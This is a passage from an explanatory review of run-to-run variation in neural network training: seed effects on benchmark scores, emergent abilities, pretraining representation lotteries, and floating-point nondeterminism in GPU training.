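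Size matters most in the last phase, when runs of larger models become similar again faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly do, and finish about as far apart as they were before training began. The measurement at 410 million weights, the largest size, includes seed 3, one of the two failed runs, which if anything should make those models look less alike than they normally are. That size is tiny by current standards, and nobody has published the same curve for models a hundred times larger.

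Agreement between seeds also varies by kind of word, which the averages don't show. After the second phase, the seeds stay close on frequent tokens but diverge sharply on rare ones, where the final models are further apart than the untrained ones were. Function words such as "the" and "of" end up more alike across seeds than nouns, verbs and adjectives do. When the team compared tokens by predictability, it found strong agreement only on those that the finished models could predict very easily.

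Two checks suggest that the pattern isn't limited to one measurement. It broadly holds when the models choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Sellam and colleagues' BERT models also show the sharp divergence and slow return, although their saved checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases.

### Runs with one to seven billion weights

If larger models become similar again after diverging, replicate runs with billions of weights should get nearly the same test scores, and on some tests they do. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. The data came in the same order every time, so only the initialization differed. They saved 21 checkpoints per run and computed the standard deviation of the test scores across the ten models at each checkpoint.

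On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, the standard deviation averaged 0.21 points. The average was 1.11 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 2.15 on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. Much of this difference comes from test length. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions and COPA has 100, so a change in two answers moves a COPA score by two points. When Madaan and colleagues scored the same models on 100 HellaSwag questions that other researchers had selected to stand in for the full test, the standard deviation rose from 0.21 to 2.06.

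According to the previous section's formula for the number of runs, detecting a one-point effect would take only one run per condition on HellaSwag, if the spread is really 0.21, but 73 on COPA.

A second cause of noise is that a test may require a skill the models have barely begun to learn. MMLU is a large exam covering dozens of subjects, and its standard form requires the model to answer with a letter from A to D. After 210 billion tokens, the ten models averaged 25.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and their scores fluctuated during training with almost no trend. Madaan and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full answers instead of the letters. The average rose to 37.5 percent, the standard deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points, and the scores climbed steadily during training. The models had evidently learned some of the material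 but not the format. A model with 13 billion weights, which the team trained for longer, learned the format quite suddenly at around 800 billion tokens.

Madaan and colleagues also recommend replacing right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, such as the probability a model gives to an answer. As evidence, they divide the average score by the standard deviation across seeds, and on COPA this ratio is 17 times higher for the continuous score. But the average includes the score a model would get without knowing anything, which is one half on COPA. After subtracting that baseline, the continuous score's ratio is only about three times higher on COPA, and on HellaSwag plain accuracy has the higher ratio. Continuous scores probably help most on short tests, where a few borderline answers can change the result noticeably.

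Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports much less encouraging results. Allen-Zhu was comparing network architectures, and trained one standard design eight times to find out how large a difference had to be to mean anything. The models had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for university research. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 on other tests of this kind. They varied more on tests where the model must write out an answer, by up to 8 and 9 points on two that involve extracting stated facts from documents. Large differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the initialization varied. HellaSwag scores and the average loss on Wikipedia text were fairly stable.

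Papers that propose a new architecture often report gains of about 2 points at this scale. Allen-Zhu concluded that most such comparisons are meaningless and turned to artificial tasks that isolate one skill at a time. Models with 1.3 billion weights lacked some of these skills. When a text gave three people's birth years and said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, every architecture got the second group's birth years right only 30 to 36 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

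The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Madaan and colleagues report standard deviations, whereas Allen-Zhu's swings appear to be gaps between the best and worst runs. Among eight draws from a normal distribution, that gap averages 2.85 standard deviations. On three tests that both studies used, covering physical common sense, social situations and school science, Madaan and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.41, 0.55 and 0.80 points. The best and worst of eight such runs would typically differ by 1.2, 1.6 and 2.3 points, which is within Allen-Zhu's range of 1 to 3. Allen-Zhu's widest swings came on tests that Madaan and colleagues did not run.

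The three-seed check in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* is between these two in size, with 3 billion weights and 21 billion tokens per run. It tests the effect of adding 500 training steps on sequences of interleaved brackets before any training on ordinary text. The three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent over ten practical tests without the extra stage, and adding it raised those scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Here the gain is several times larger than the differences between seeds, so three runs are enough to make it convincing.

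On the grammar test, the sign of the effect changed with the seed. Even the untreated models differed from each other by 1.6 points, more than the effect varied. The effect on sentences with quantifiers such as "every" was −8.7 points for one seed and +3.9 for another. The team had also trained one pair of models, with and without the brackets, for each of 12 combinations of size and data. Judging by the last checkpoint instead of an average over the second half of training reversed the sign of the grammar effect in six of the 12, but did not reverse the practical gain in any. The grammar score is unsteady even within one run, so part of the apparent difference between seeds depends on when training stopped.

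The grammar test has tens of thousands of sentence pairs, but it probably averages out noise only as well as a much shorter test would. A program generated the pairs from templates, so a model whose answer changes on one pair may well change its answers on hundreds of similar ones.

### Why some results repeat better than others

| Replicate set | Runs | Weights | Tokens per run | Steadier across seeds | Less steady |
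|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | 25 | 110 million | 262 billion | Pronoun accuracy, within about 1.2 points | Stereotype score, 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | 10 per size | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion | Average accuracy, except in two runs | Individual answers, kappa about 0.5 |
| Allen-Zhu | 8 | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | HellaSwag and loss on Wikipedia | Fact extraction, swings up to 9 points |
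| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* | 3 | 3 billion | 21 billion | Average of ten tests, range 0.5 points | Grammar, range 1.6 points |
| Madaan and colleagues | 10 | 7 billion | 210 billion | HellaSwag, standard deviation 0.21 points | COPA, standard deviation 2.15 points |

The steady results in the table all average over many separate predictions of a kind that the models have had ample opportunity to learn. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because HellaSwag is steady at 1.3, 3 and 7 billion weights, and every set also contains something that varies much more.

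The loss varies least between seeds because training reduces it directly and because it averages over every token in the text, most of which are common. If one seed does a little better on some contexts and another does a little better on others, the differences cancel. For the same reason, two models can have the same total accuracy while disagreeing on a third of the questions.

A rare word or obscure fact appears only a few times in the training data, so what a model learns about it probably depends more on the model's state at those moments than it would for a common one. Errors on rare items also add almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to reduce the resulting differences between runs. This explanation is consistent with what Fehlauer and colleagues found for rare tokens, though they measured divergence and did not test its cause.

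A laboratory therefore cannot tell from the loss curve whether a second run would give it the same model. Traits that matter for safety often look more like the right-hand column of the table, because the behaviour is rare, the test has only a few dozen or a few hundred scenarios, and the model may be close to the threshold for showing the behaviour. None of these five sets was tested for deception or anything like it, and the largest of the models was trained on less than a twentieth as much text as Olmo 3.

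## Experiments with many seeds in small models

None of the replicate sets in the previous section had more than 25 runs of one recipe, and most had ten or fewer. Ten runs give a rough idea of how widely scores spread, but they are too few to show whether the scores form one cluster or several. If one run in ten belongs to a separate cluster, a sample of ten will miss it 35 percent of the time. To see the shape of the distribution, researchers have trained small models, or repeated short training stages, hundreds or thousands of times.

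### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

An early experiment of this kind used BERT, a model from 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained copy 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93 percent of the time on average.

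The team then tested the models on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object had changed places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will classify it as doing so if it follows the crude rule that a sentence implies any other sentence whose words all appear in it. A model can use this shortcut and still do well on the ordinary test. On the swapped sentences, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, with an average of 19 percent and a standard deviation of 17 points.

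A model that scored 0 had answered yes to every swapped pair, as the word rule predicts. The best model had learned that it matters who visited whom, but not reliably, since guessing would score 50. The seed made a large difference for these simple active sentences but almost none for passive ones, which no run learned to handle. Given "The student was stopped by the doctor", nearly all the models wrongly labeled it as implying that the student stopped the doctor, and the best model was right only 4 percent of the time on sentences like this.

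McCoy and colleagues suspect that the recipe is underspecified. They also point out that children learn much the same grammar from very different sentences, whereas these models learned different grammars from identical sentences.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) later found some structure in this variation. It measured how the loss changed along a straight line between the weights of one fine-tuned model and another, and found that the models fell into two clusters. Models in the larger cluster tended to use rules that depend partly on how words group into phrases, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Cluster membership explains part of the spread on the word-overlap test, though models near the boundary behave a little like those in the other cluster.

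A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid the shortcut. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and the far larger GPT-3 scored about the same on this test after fine-tuning on the same data. Both models are old, and the comparison doesn't measure how much either would vary between seeds.

### When differences between runs are sampling noise

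The strongest argument for not worrying about seeds comes from image classifiers. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories. Accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Published improvements on this test have often been smaller than that gap.

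To find out whether the highest-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A developer who trained many copies and kept the best one would therefore gain almost nothing on new photographs.

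The reason is that the errors are almost independent. In one pair of test images, 36.2 percent of the runs got the first right and 60.7 percent got the second right. If the two had nothing to do with each other, 21.97 percent of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. If errors on different images are independent, then the variance of the score on a test of $n$ images is

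$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Real differences in quality between runs can explain only the small excess. Jordan estimates that the runs' accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar photographs.

The same reasoning may explain the steadiest results in the previous section. The scores of Madaan and colleagues' ten models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Independent errors alone would produce that much variation if exactly one model in a typical pair was right on about 9 percent of the questions. That seems quite possible, so the ten models may have been equally good at the task.

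The same experiments show that Jordan's argument holds only when training is long enough and stable. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the runs really did differ in quality, with a standard deviation of about 0.52 points. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning sometimes goes badly wrong.

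Most importantly for the BERT result, the test has to resemble the training data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan says the cause is unknown. However, the real variance between runs equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen test items, so it can be large only if runs that fail on one item tend to fail on many others. A run that has learned the word-overlap rule will fail on nearly every swapped sentence, while ordinary test items rarely depend on any one rule.

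The 100 BERT models averaged 19 percent accuracy on 1,000 swapped sentences, with a standard deviation of 17 points across models. If the models had differed only through independent errors on each sentence, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.2 points. A longer test would reduce the variation due to such errors, but the much larger differences between models would remain.

### Two clusters behind a sudden jump

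Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. One explanation is that each ability requires a model of a certain size. Another is that harsh scoring creates the jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a third explanation, which requires many training runs at every size to test.

The main task was addition. The researchers trained small language models on problems with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, which were longer than any the models had seen. They trained 200 models at each of more than a dozen sizes, varying only the seed within each size. The smallest models all failed. At intermediate sizes, most runs either failed most of the test problems or solved most of them, and few scored in between. As size increased further, more runs solved most of the problems.

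A gradual rise in the probability of success can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose that successful runs score 90, failed runs score 5, and the probability of success at four increasing model sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average score then rises in a straight line, from 22 to 39, 56 and 73. But a laboratory that trains one model per size would not see this average. It might get 5, 5, 90 and 90, and conclude that models suddenly learn addition at the third size. It would get scores that jump once and never fall 54 percent of the time, and scores that fall at least once as the models get larger 39 percent of the time.

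The real data looked much like this. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually. In a similar experiment on counting, with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues picked out one seed whose scores jumped as size increased and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. A given seed produces unrelated initial weights at different sizes, so these two curves reflect luck at each size rather than a lasting property of the seed.

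These experiments do show size thresholds. Successful addition runs first appeared, rather abruptly, at 3 layers when the team varied depth and at 2 attention heads per layer when it varied width. (Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current prediction.) Most runs at those sizes still failed, so someone who trained only one model per size would probably overestimate the minimum size.

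On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, and the average fell only because a smaller proportion of runs succeeded.

#### The test with a continuous measure

All-or-nothing scoring can also produce jumps in measured performance. Suppose a sum has a 40-digit answer, which counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 95 percent of the time, independently, will get the whole answer right 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per digit, that rises to 67 percent. A modest, steady improvement then looks like a breakthrough, and two runs of nearly equal skill might look like a success and a failure.

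Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a measure that has no threshold. For each sum $x$ in the test set $X$, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, and then averaged over all sums:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \, L_i(x)$$

Here $L_i(x)$ is the loss on the $i$-th token. They used the token with the highest loss because mistakes are rare, and averaging over all tokens would hide them. This measure changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change, but the runs still formed two clusters. For counting, the cluster of failed runs was more spread out and harder to distinguish.

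#### Qwen models and multiple-choice questions

The team also looked for clusters in a real language model, the 0.5-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Pretraining it hundreds of times was not feasible, so they reset only the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further. They trained 80 such copies on each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the large exam described earlier.

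With 5 percent exam questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to 0 because they didn't answer with one of the four letters. With 10 percent, one cluster of copies stayed near 0 and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies learned the format. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned it in every run at 10 percent, and its runs split into clusters only when the mixture contained fewer questions.

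The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy. In a statistical test, the chance of such a pattern arising from a single-peaked distribution was below 0.1 percent. But the training losses of the same 80 copies formed a single smooth hump.

However, all the copies came from one pretrained model, and they differed mainly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. The experiment shows that whether a model of this size recovers a skill from scarce data can depend on luck, but it doesn't measure how much luck affected Qwen's original pretraining.

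#### Larger models that commit to different rules

In the addition experiment, larger models were more likely to succeed, but a third experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives reason to doubt that large models all end up alike. They trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary verb, as English does. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

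With 3 layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70 percent correct on sentences where the two rules disagree, so they had not fully adopted either rule. With 6 layers, most runs scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. The larger models were more consistent within each run, but their results varied more from run to run. Changing the other sentences in the training data made the English rule more common, but some runs still learned the wrong rule even with the most favourable mixture.

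### When a skill appears during training

Runs could form clusters at the end of training because some never find the solution, or because training stops before they find it. Saved checkpoints can help to tell these cases apart. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia models. In one task, the model sees a series of numbers, then the same series without its last number, and has to supply that number.

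All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million learned to do this, but some runs of smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at quite different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, reports that in one of the largest models, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6. The jump happened between two checkpoints a thousand steps apart, so it may have taken as many as two billion tokens.

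Baherwani and colleagues traced these jumps to attention patterns, meaning which earlier tokens each attention head draws on. They took the patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Transferring the patterns of the 16 most important heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint evidently already had nearly everything else the task requires.

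To study how a network finds such a pattern, the researchers trained a tiny one on an artificial task in which each output depends on 3 of 16 input bits. The network learned one output at a time, each after a long plateau, and the order differed between seeds. When they nudged its attention toward the right bits, the plateaus disappeared. Adding heads helped more than making each head larger. If each head is another chance to find the right pattern, that would explain why larger models acquire skills earlier and more reliably. This is a plausible explanation for the Pythia results too, although larger Pythia models differ from smaller ones in more than the number of heads.

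The training method also affects how much the seed matters. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 models on each of several tasks and used a hidden Markov model to sort their checkpoints into states, as van der Wal and colleagues later did with Pythia. When models learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, some runs took a direct route, while others took detours and converged thousands of passes through the data later. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier took the same route. But when Hu and colleagues removed two stabilizing features from the classifier, its runs took different routes too, and adding similar features to the arithmetic models made their runs more alike.

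### A lottery over internal maps

In the experiments described so far, researchers tested the trained model directly. The pretraining seed might also have effects that appear only after the model is fine-tuned for a new purpose. Yang and Park (2026) studied this possibility in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using an artificial world where they knew exactly what a model should learn.

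The world consists of 5,175 cities with real coordinates, divided into the Americas and everywhere else. The training text contains only lines such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities, and similar statements for six other geometric tasks. It never states the coordinates, so a model has to form something like a map to predict these lines well. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small networks on this text with different seeds.

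They then fine-tuned each network on a new task, which was to find the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups, so a network could do well only if it had placed both groups on the same map.

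The final pretraining losses of the 278 networks were within 5 percent of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 networks reached 0.30, and 216 were at or below 0.205. Yang and Park treat scores up to 0.205 as no generalization, because a network can get 0.10 by always giving the same angle, and networks whose training text never related the two groups got up to 0.20. They use score cut-offs to sort the networks into four tiers, but the scores seem to form a large group of failures with a thin tail of successes, rather than separate clusters like those in the addition experiment. The scores are slightly inflated because each is the highest that a network reached at any point during fine-tuning.

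A developer could not have picked out the good networks by their loss. Networks with lower loss did somewhat better on average, with a correlation of −0.41 between loss and accuracy, but only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the best 15. Ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning did not identify the good networks either. The median network got 89 percent on new questions about cities in one group, but many that did well on those questions failed on the mixed ones. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the checkpoint at which each had reached the same loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

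Luck in fine-tuning mattered less. When Yang and Park chose 43 networks at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 74 percent of the variance in accuracy. (A smaller set gave 90 percent, but they had chosen it to include both very good and very bad networks, which inflates the figure.)

#### Crossing ten initializations with ten data orders

To test whether a lucky seed's results come from its initialization or its data order, Yang and Park combined every initialization with every data order from ten seeds. Of the 100 combinations, 90 were new and each needed a complete pretraining run. If good initializations existed, they would do well with most data orders, and good data orders would do well with most initializations.

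A seed's original score had little correlation with the average score of its initialization under other data orders (−0.12) or the average score of its data order under other initializations (0.02). The best of the ten seeds originally scored about 0.41, but its initialization averaged 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initializations. The best new combination of initialization and data order scored 0.36, although the two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

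Of the 90 new networks, 14 (16 percent) scored above 0.205, compared with 22 percent of the original 278. The recombined networks did about as well as networks with entirely new seeds, as expected if a high score depended on the combination of seeds.

The experiment has two weaknesses. With only ten seeds, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the initialization or the data order. Yang and Park also trained each combination only once, so they can't fully separate a real interaction from other noise. They therefore describe the grid only as evidence of an interaction.

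#### Copying a representation from one run to another

Yang and Park suspected that the difference lay in each network's representation of the cities, the pattern of activity that a city's name produces inside the network. They recorded this pattern after the fifth of six layers. They first tried feeding each city's true coordinates into a network during training, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they fed in the coordinates of the wrong cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17. A correct map is therefore enough for the task, though this doesn't show that the lucky networks had succeeded by forming one.

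The more direct test transferred the representation of a good network, the teacher, to a bad one. In the first stage, the bad network continued training on ordinary text, with an extra penalty for differing from the teacher's internal activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the activity after layer 5 when a network with weights $\theta$ processes the text $x$. In the second stage, Yang and Park fine-tuned the network on angles and kept the penalty. For comparison, they trained the same bad networks to imitate the teacher's predictions instead.

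| Treatment before and during fine-tuning | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Imitate the teacher's predictions | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copy the representation, then fine-tune without the penalty | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copy the representation and keep the penalty | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Imitating the teacher's predictions made the networks answer more like the teacher on ordinary text, but it did not help them with the new task. Two networks can therefore behave much the same on everything they have learned so far and still differ in what they will learn next. This makes it hard to judge a pretrained model by its outputs alone.

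Copying worked even for networks whose training text had never related the two groups of cities. One of these networks rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Simply training such networks on the missing relations afterwards failed in all 25 attempts, which suggests that, at least in this world, it was hard for networks to learn later what they had missed in pretraining.

But the third row of the table shows that a copied representation doesn't survive ordinary fine-tuning very well. The network needed the teacher's influence until the end. Yang and Park also copied 274 different networks into the same bad one. The results had a correlation of 0.70 with how well each teacher itself generalized under a special form of fine-tuning that limits changes to the representation. In a related comparison with 29 teachers, the results did not track the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21),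 even though those scores defined the lottery. Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning reshapes the representation, so the score also depends on how much damage it does. If so, the representation at the end of pretraining is only part of what makes a run lucky.

#### The check in Pythia models

Yang and Park repeated the transfer with the ten Pythia seeds at 160 million and at 410 million weights. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. For 240 of 400 people, the training text also included the answer to the combined question of which country the person lives in. They then tested the models on that question for the other 160 people, where guessing would score 0.05. Across seeds, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 at the larger.

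In models with 160 million weights, copying the representation of a strong seed into the weakest one raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that held the weak model close to its own earlier representation scored 0.26. At 410 million weights, copying from late layers raised two weak models from 0.28 and 0.37 to around 0.5, and scored higher than the control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from earlier layers added little or nothing.

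These results make it less likely that the transfer happens only in the city world. They are weaker evidence for the lottery, because each size has only ten seeds and the larger size includes the two runs that van der Wal and colleagues found had gone wrong. Yang and Park also chose late layers and a weak penalty only after their first attempt at 410 million weights, which used earlier layers and a stronger penalty, failed to beat the control.

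The main results come from an artificial world, and Yang and Park say it is unknown whether the lottery occurs in pretraining at larger scales. Copying a representation raised bad networks to about 0.28, far below the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates. They also could not identify which property of a representation makes it a good one. The most useful predictor they found was a simple probe for reading the answer to an angle question from the network's internal activity before any fine-tuning. Of the 27 networks it ranked highest, 7 were among the best 15, which is much better than chance but leaves out more than half of the best networks.

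## Which source of chance makes two runs differ

A new seed usually changes both the initialization and the data order. Computing noise, the small rounding differences that no seed controls, can also make two runs differ. Post-training an assistant introduces all of these sources of chance again. To find out which sources matter, researchers hold some fixed and let the others vary.

### Crossing initialization with data order

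A crossed design combines every initialization with every data order, as Yang and Park did with ten of each in their world of cities. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, had earlier built much larger grids for fine-tuning a version of BERT with 340 million weights. All the weights came from one pretrained copy except the 2,048 in a new classifier on top, so "initialization" here means the starting values of those 2,048. They combined 25 initializations with 25 data orders for each of three small tasks, and 15 with 15 for a larger task, for a total of 2,100 runs.

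The score of the run with initialization $i$ and data order $j$ splits into parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + I_i + D_j + (ID)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$I_i$ is the advantage initialization $i$ has regardless of data order, and $D_j$ is the advantage data order $j$ has regardless of initialization. $(ID)_{ij}$ is the effect specific to their combination, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is computing noise. The last two terms can't be separated with only one run per combination.

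On a task about recognizing paraphrases, the 625 scores had a standard deviation of 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation still averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initialization and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Squaring these figures suggests that initialization alone explains roughly 10 percent of the variance and data order alone about 6 percent, leaving more than 80 percent for their combination and noise. Part of that spread comes from runs that failed outright and did about as well as always giving the most common answer.

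Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task. This test is too lenient, because the best and worst of 25 seeds are picked from 300 possible pairs and will look different even if all the seeds are equally good. Multiplying each p-value by 300, a strict correction, leaves only two of the eight comparisons below 0.05. Reusing the same starting classifier on all four tasks gave better evidence. One initialization ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which is hard to explain by luck.

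Yang and Park found no such lucky initializations, but they had only ten, and they were initializing a whole network.

Initialization and data order seem to matter about equally in pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports sets of five runs of a model with 300 million weights. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances added, the last figure would be about 0.0105, but a standard deviation estimated from five runs is only accurate to within about a third. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that both sources affected out-of-distribution behaviour to a similar degree and that neither affected in-distribution accuracy. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares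 Pythia models that differ only in initialization or only in data order, and suggests that data order may have somewhat more effect on how much each kind of text contributes to learning.

### Why a fixed seed does not fix the model

Even if an experimenter fixes both the initialization and the data order, two runs on graphics processors will usually still diverge because of how computers add numbers.

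A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each value, about seven in the common single-precision format. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8$. The computer rounds the sum in parentheses back to $10^8$, so the subtraction gives 0. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, $10^{-6}$. The order of the additions can therefore change the result.

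A graphics processor computes a gradient by splitting a long sum among hundreds of units that work in parallel. In the fastest method, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run. In language models this happens mainly in attention during the backward pass, the stage of each training step that computes the gradient.

Programmers can force the units to add in a fixed order, but then some units have to wait. Qiang and colleagues found that this waiting slowed the backward pass of one widely used attention program by up to 37.9 percent, and they recovered some of the lost speed with a better schedule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes software that fixes the order throughout training with very little loss of speed.

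Fixing the order of the sums helps only while the hardware stays the same. Spreading the work over four processors instead of two regroups the sums, and chips from different makers round intermediate results differently. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by making the sums exact, so their order no longer matters. They trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical weights to the last bit. In the larger configurations they tested, exact sums made each step take 12 to 61 percent longer.

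A laboratory can therefore repeat a run exactly if it accepts the tradeoffs. Exact repeats are useful for finding bugs and for checking that a published model came from the stated data and code. They don't help estimate run-to-run variance, since the second model is a copy of the first.

### How a rounding error becomes a different model

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested whether computing noise matters far less than different starting weights. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of chance while holding the others fixed.

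| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Computing noise | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

If the four sources acted independently, their variances would add and the standard deviation in the last row would be about 0.47 points. It is 0.26, so each source seems to set off the same process, after which the others change little. Jordan's argument about independent errors fits these figures closely. If two models disagree on 10.7 percent of 10,000 images, and the disagreements are independent across images, their accuracies would have a standard deviation of at most 0.23 points.

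Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would make two runs differ. They picked one weight in the first layer and moved it to the next number the computer can represent, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed only by such a change, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both runs ended at about 90 percent accuracy but produced different models. Changing other weights in the same way produced nearly as much variability as all the ordinary sources of chance combined.

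#### Nudging a network partway through training

In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues studied when during training a network is this sensitive. They trained an image classifier up to some step, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both on exactly the same batches with no computing noise. Any difference at the end therefore came from the change to the weights.

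They measured the difference mainly by the loss barrier. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the final weights of the two networks and $\ell$ is the training loss, the barrier is

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\; \ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta').$$

This formula blends the two networks' weights in every proportion and measures how much worse the worst blend is than the networks themselves. A barrier near zero means both networks ended in the same low-loss valley, while a high barrier means training took them to different ones.

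Kwok and colleagues found that at the start of training, a nudge of 0.01 percent of the initial weights' magnitude reliably produced a high barrier, and changing a single weight was enough. The same nudge had much less effect only 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only nudges of about 10 percent of the initial weights' magnitude produced any barrier.

Two networks that compute the same function can have a high barrier between them simply because their neurons are in a different order. The team therefore tried matching up the neurons of the two networks before blending them, but this did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but combining these changes did not remove the sensitivity. Despite the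 paper's title, the differences did not grow exponentially over training, unlike in a simple chaotic system.

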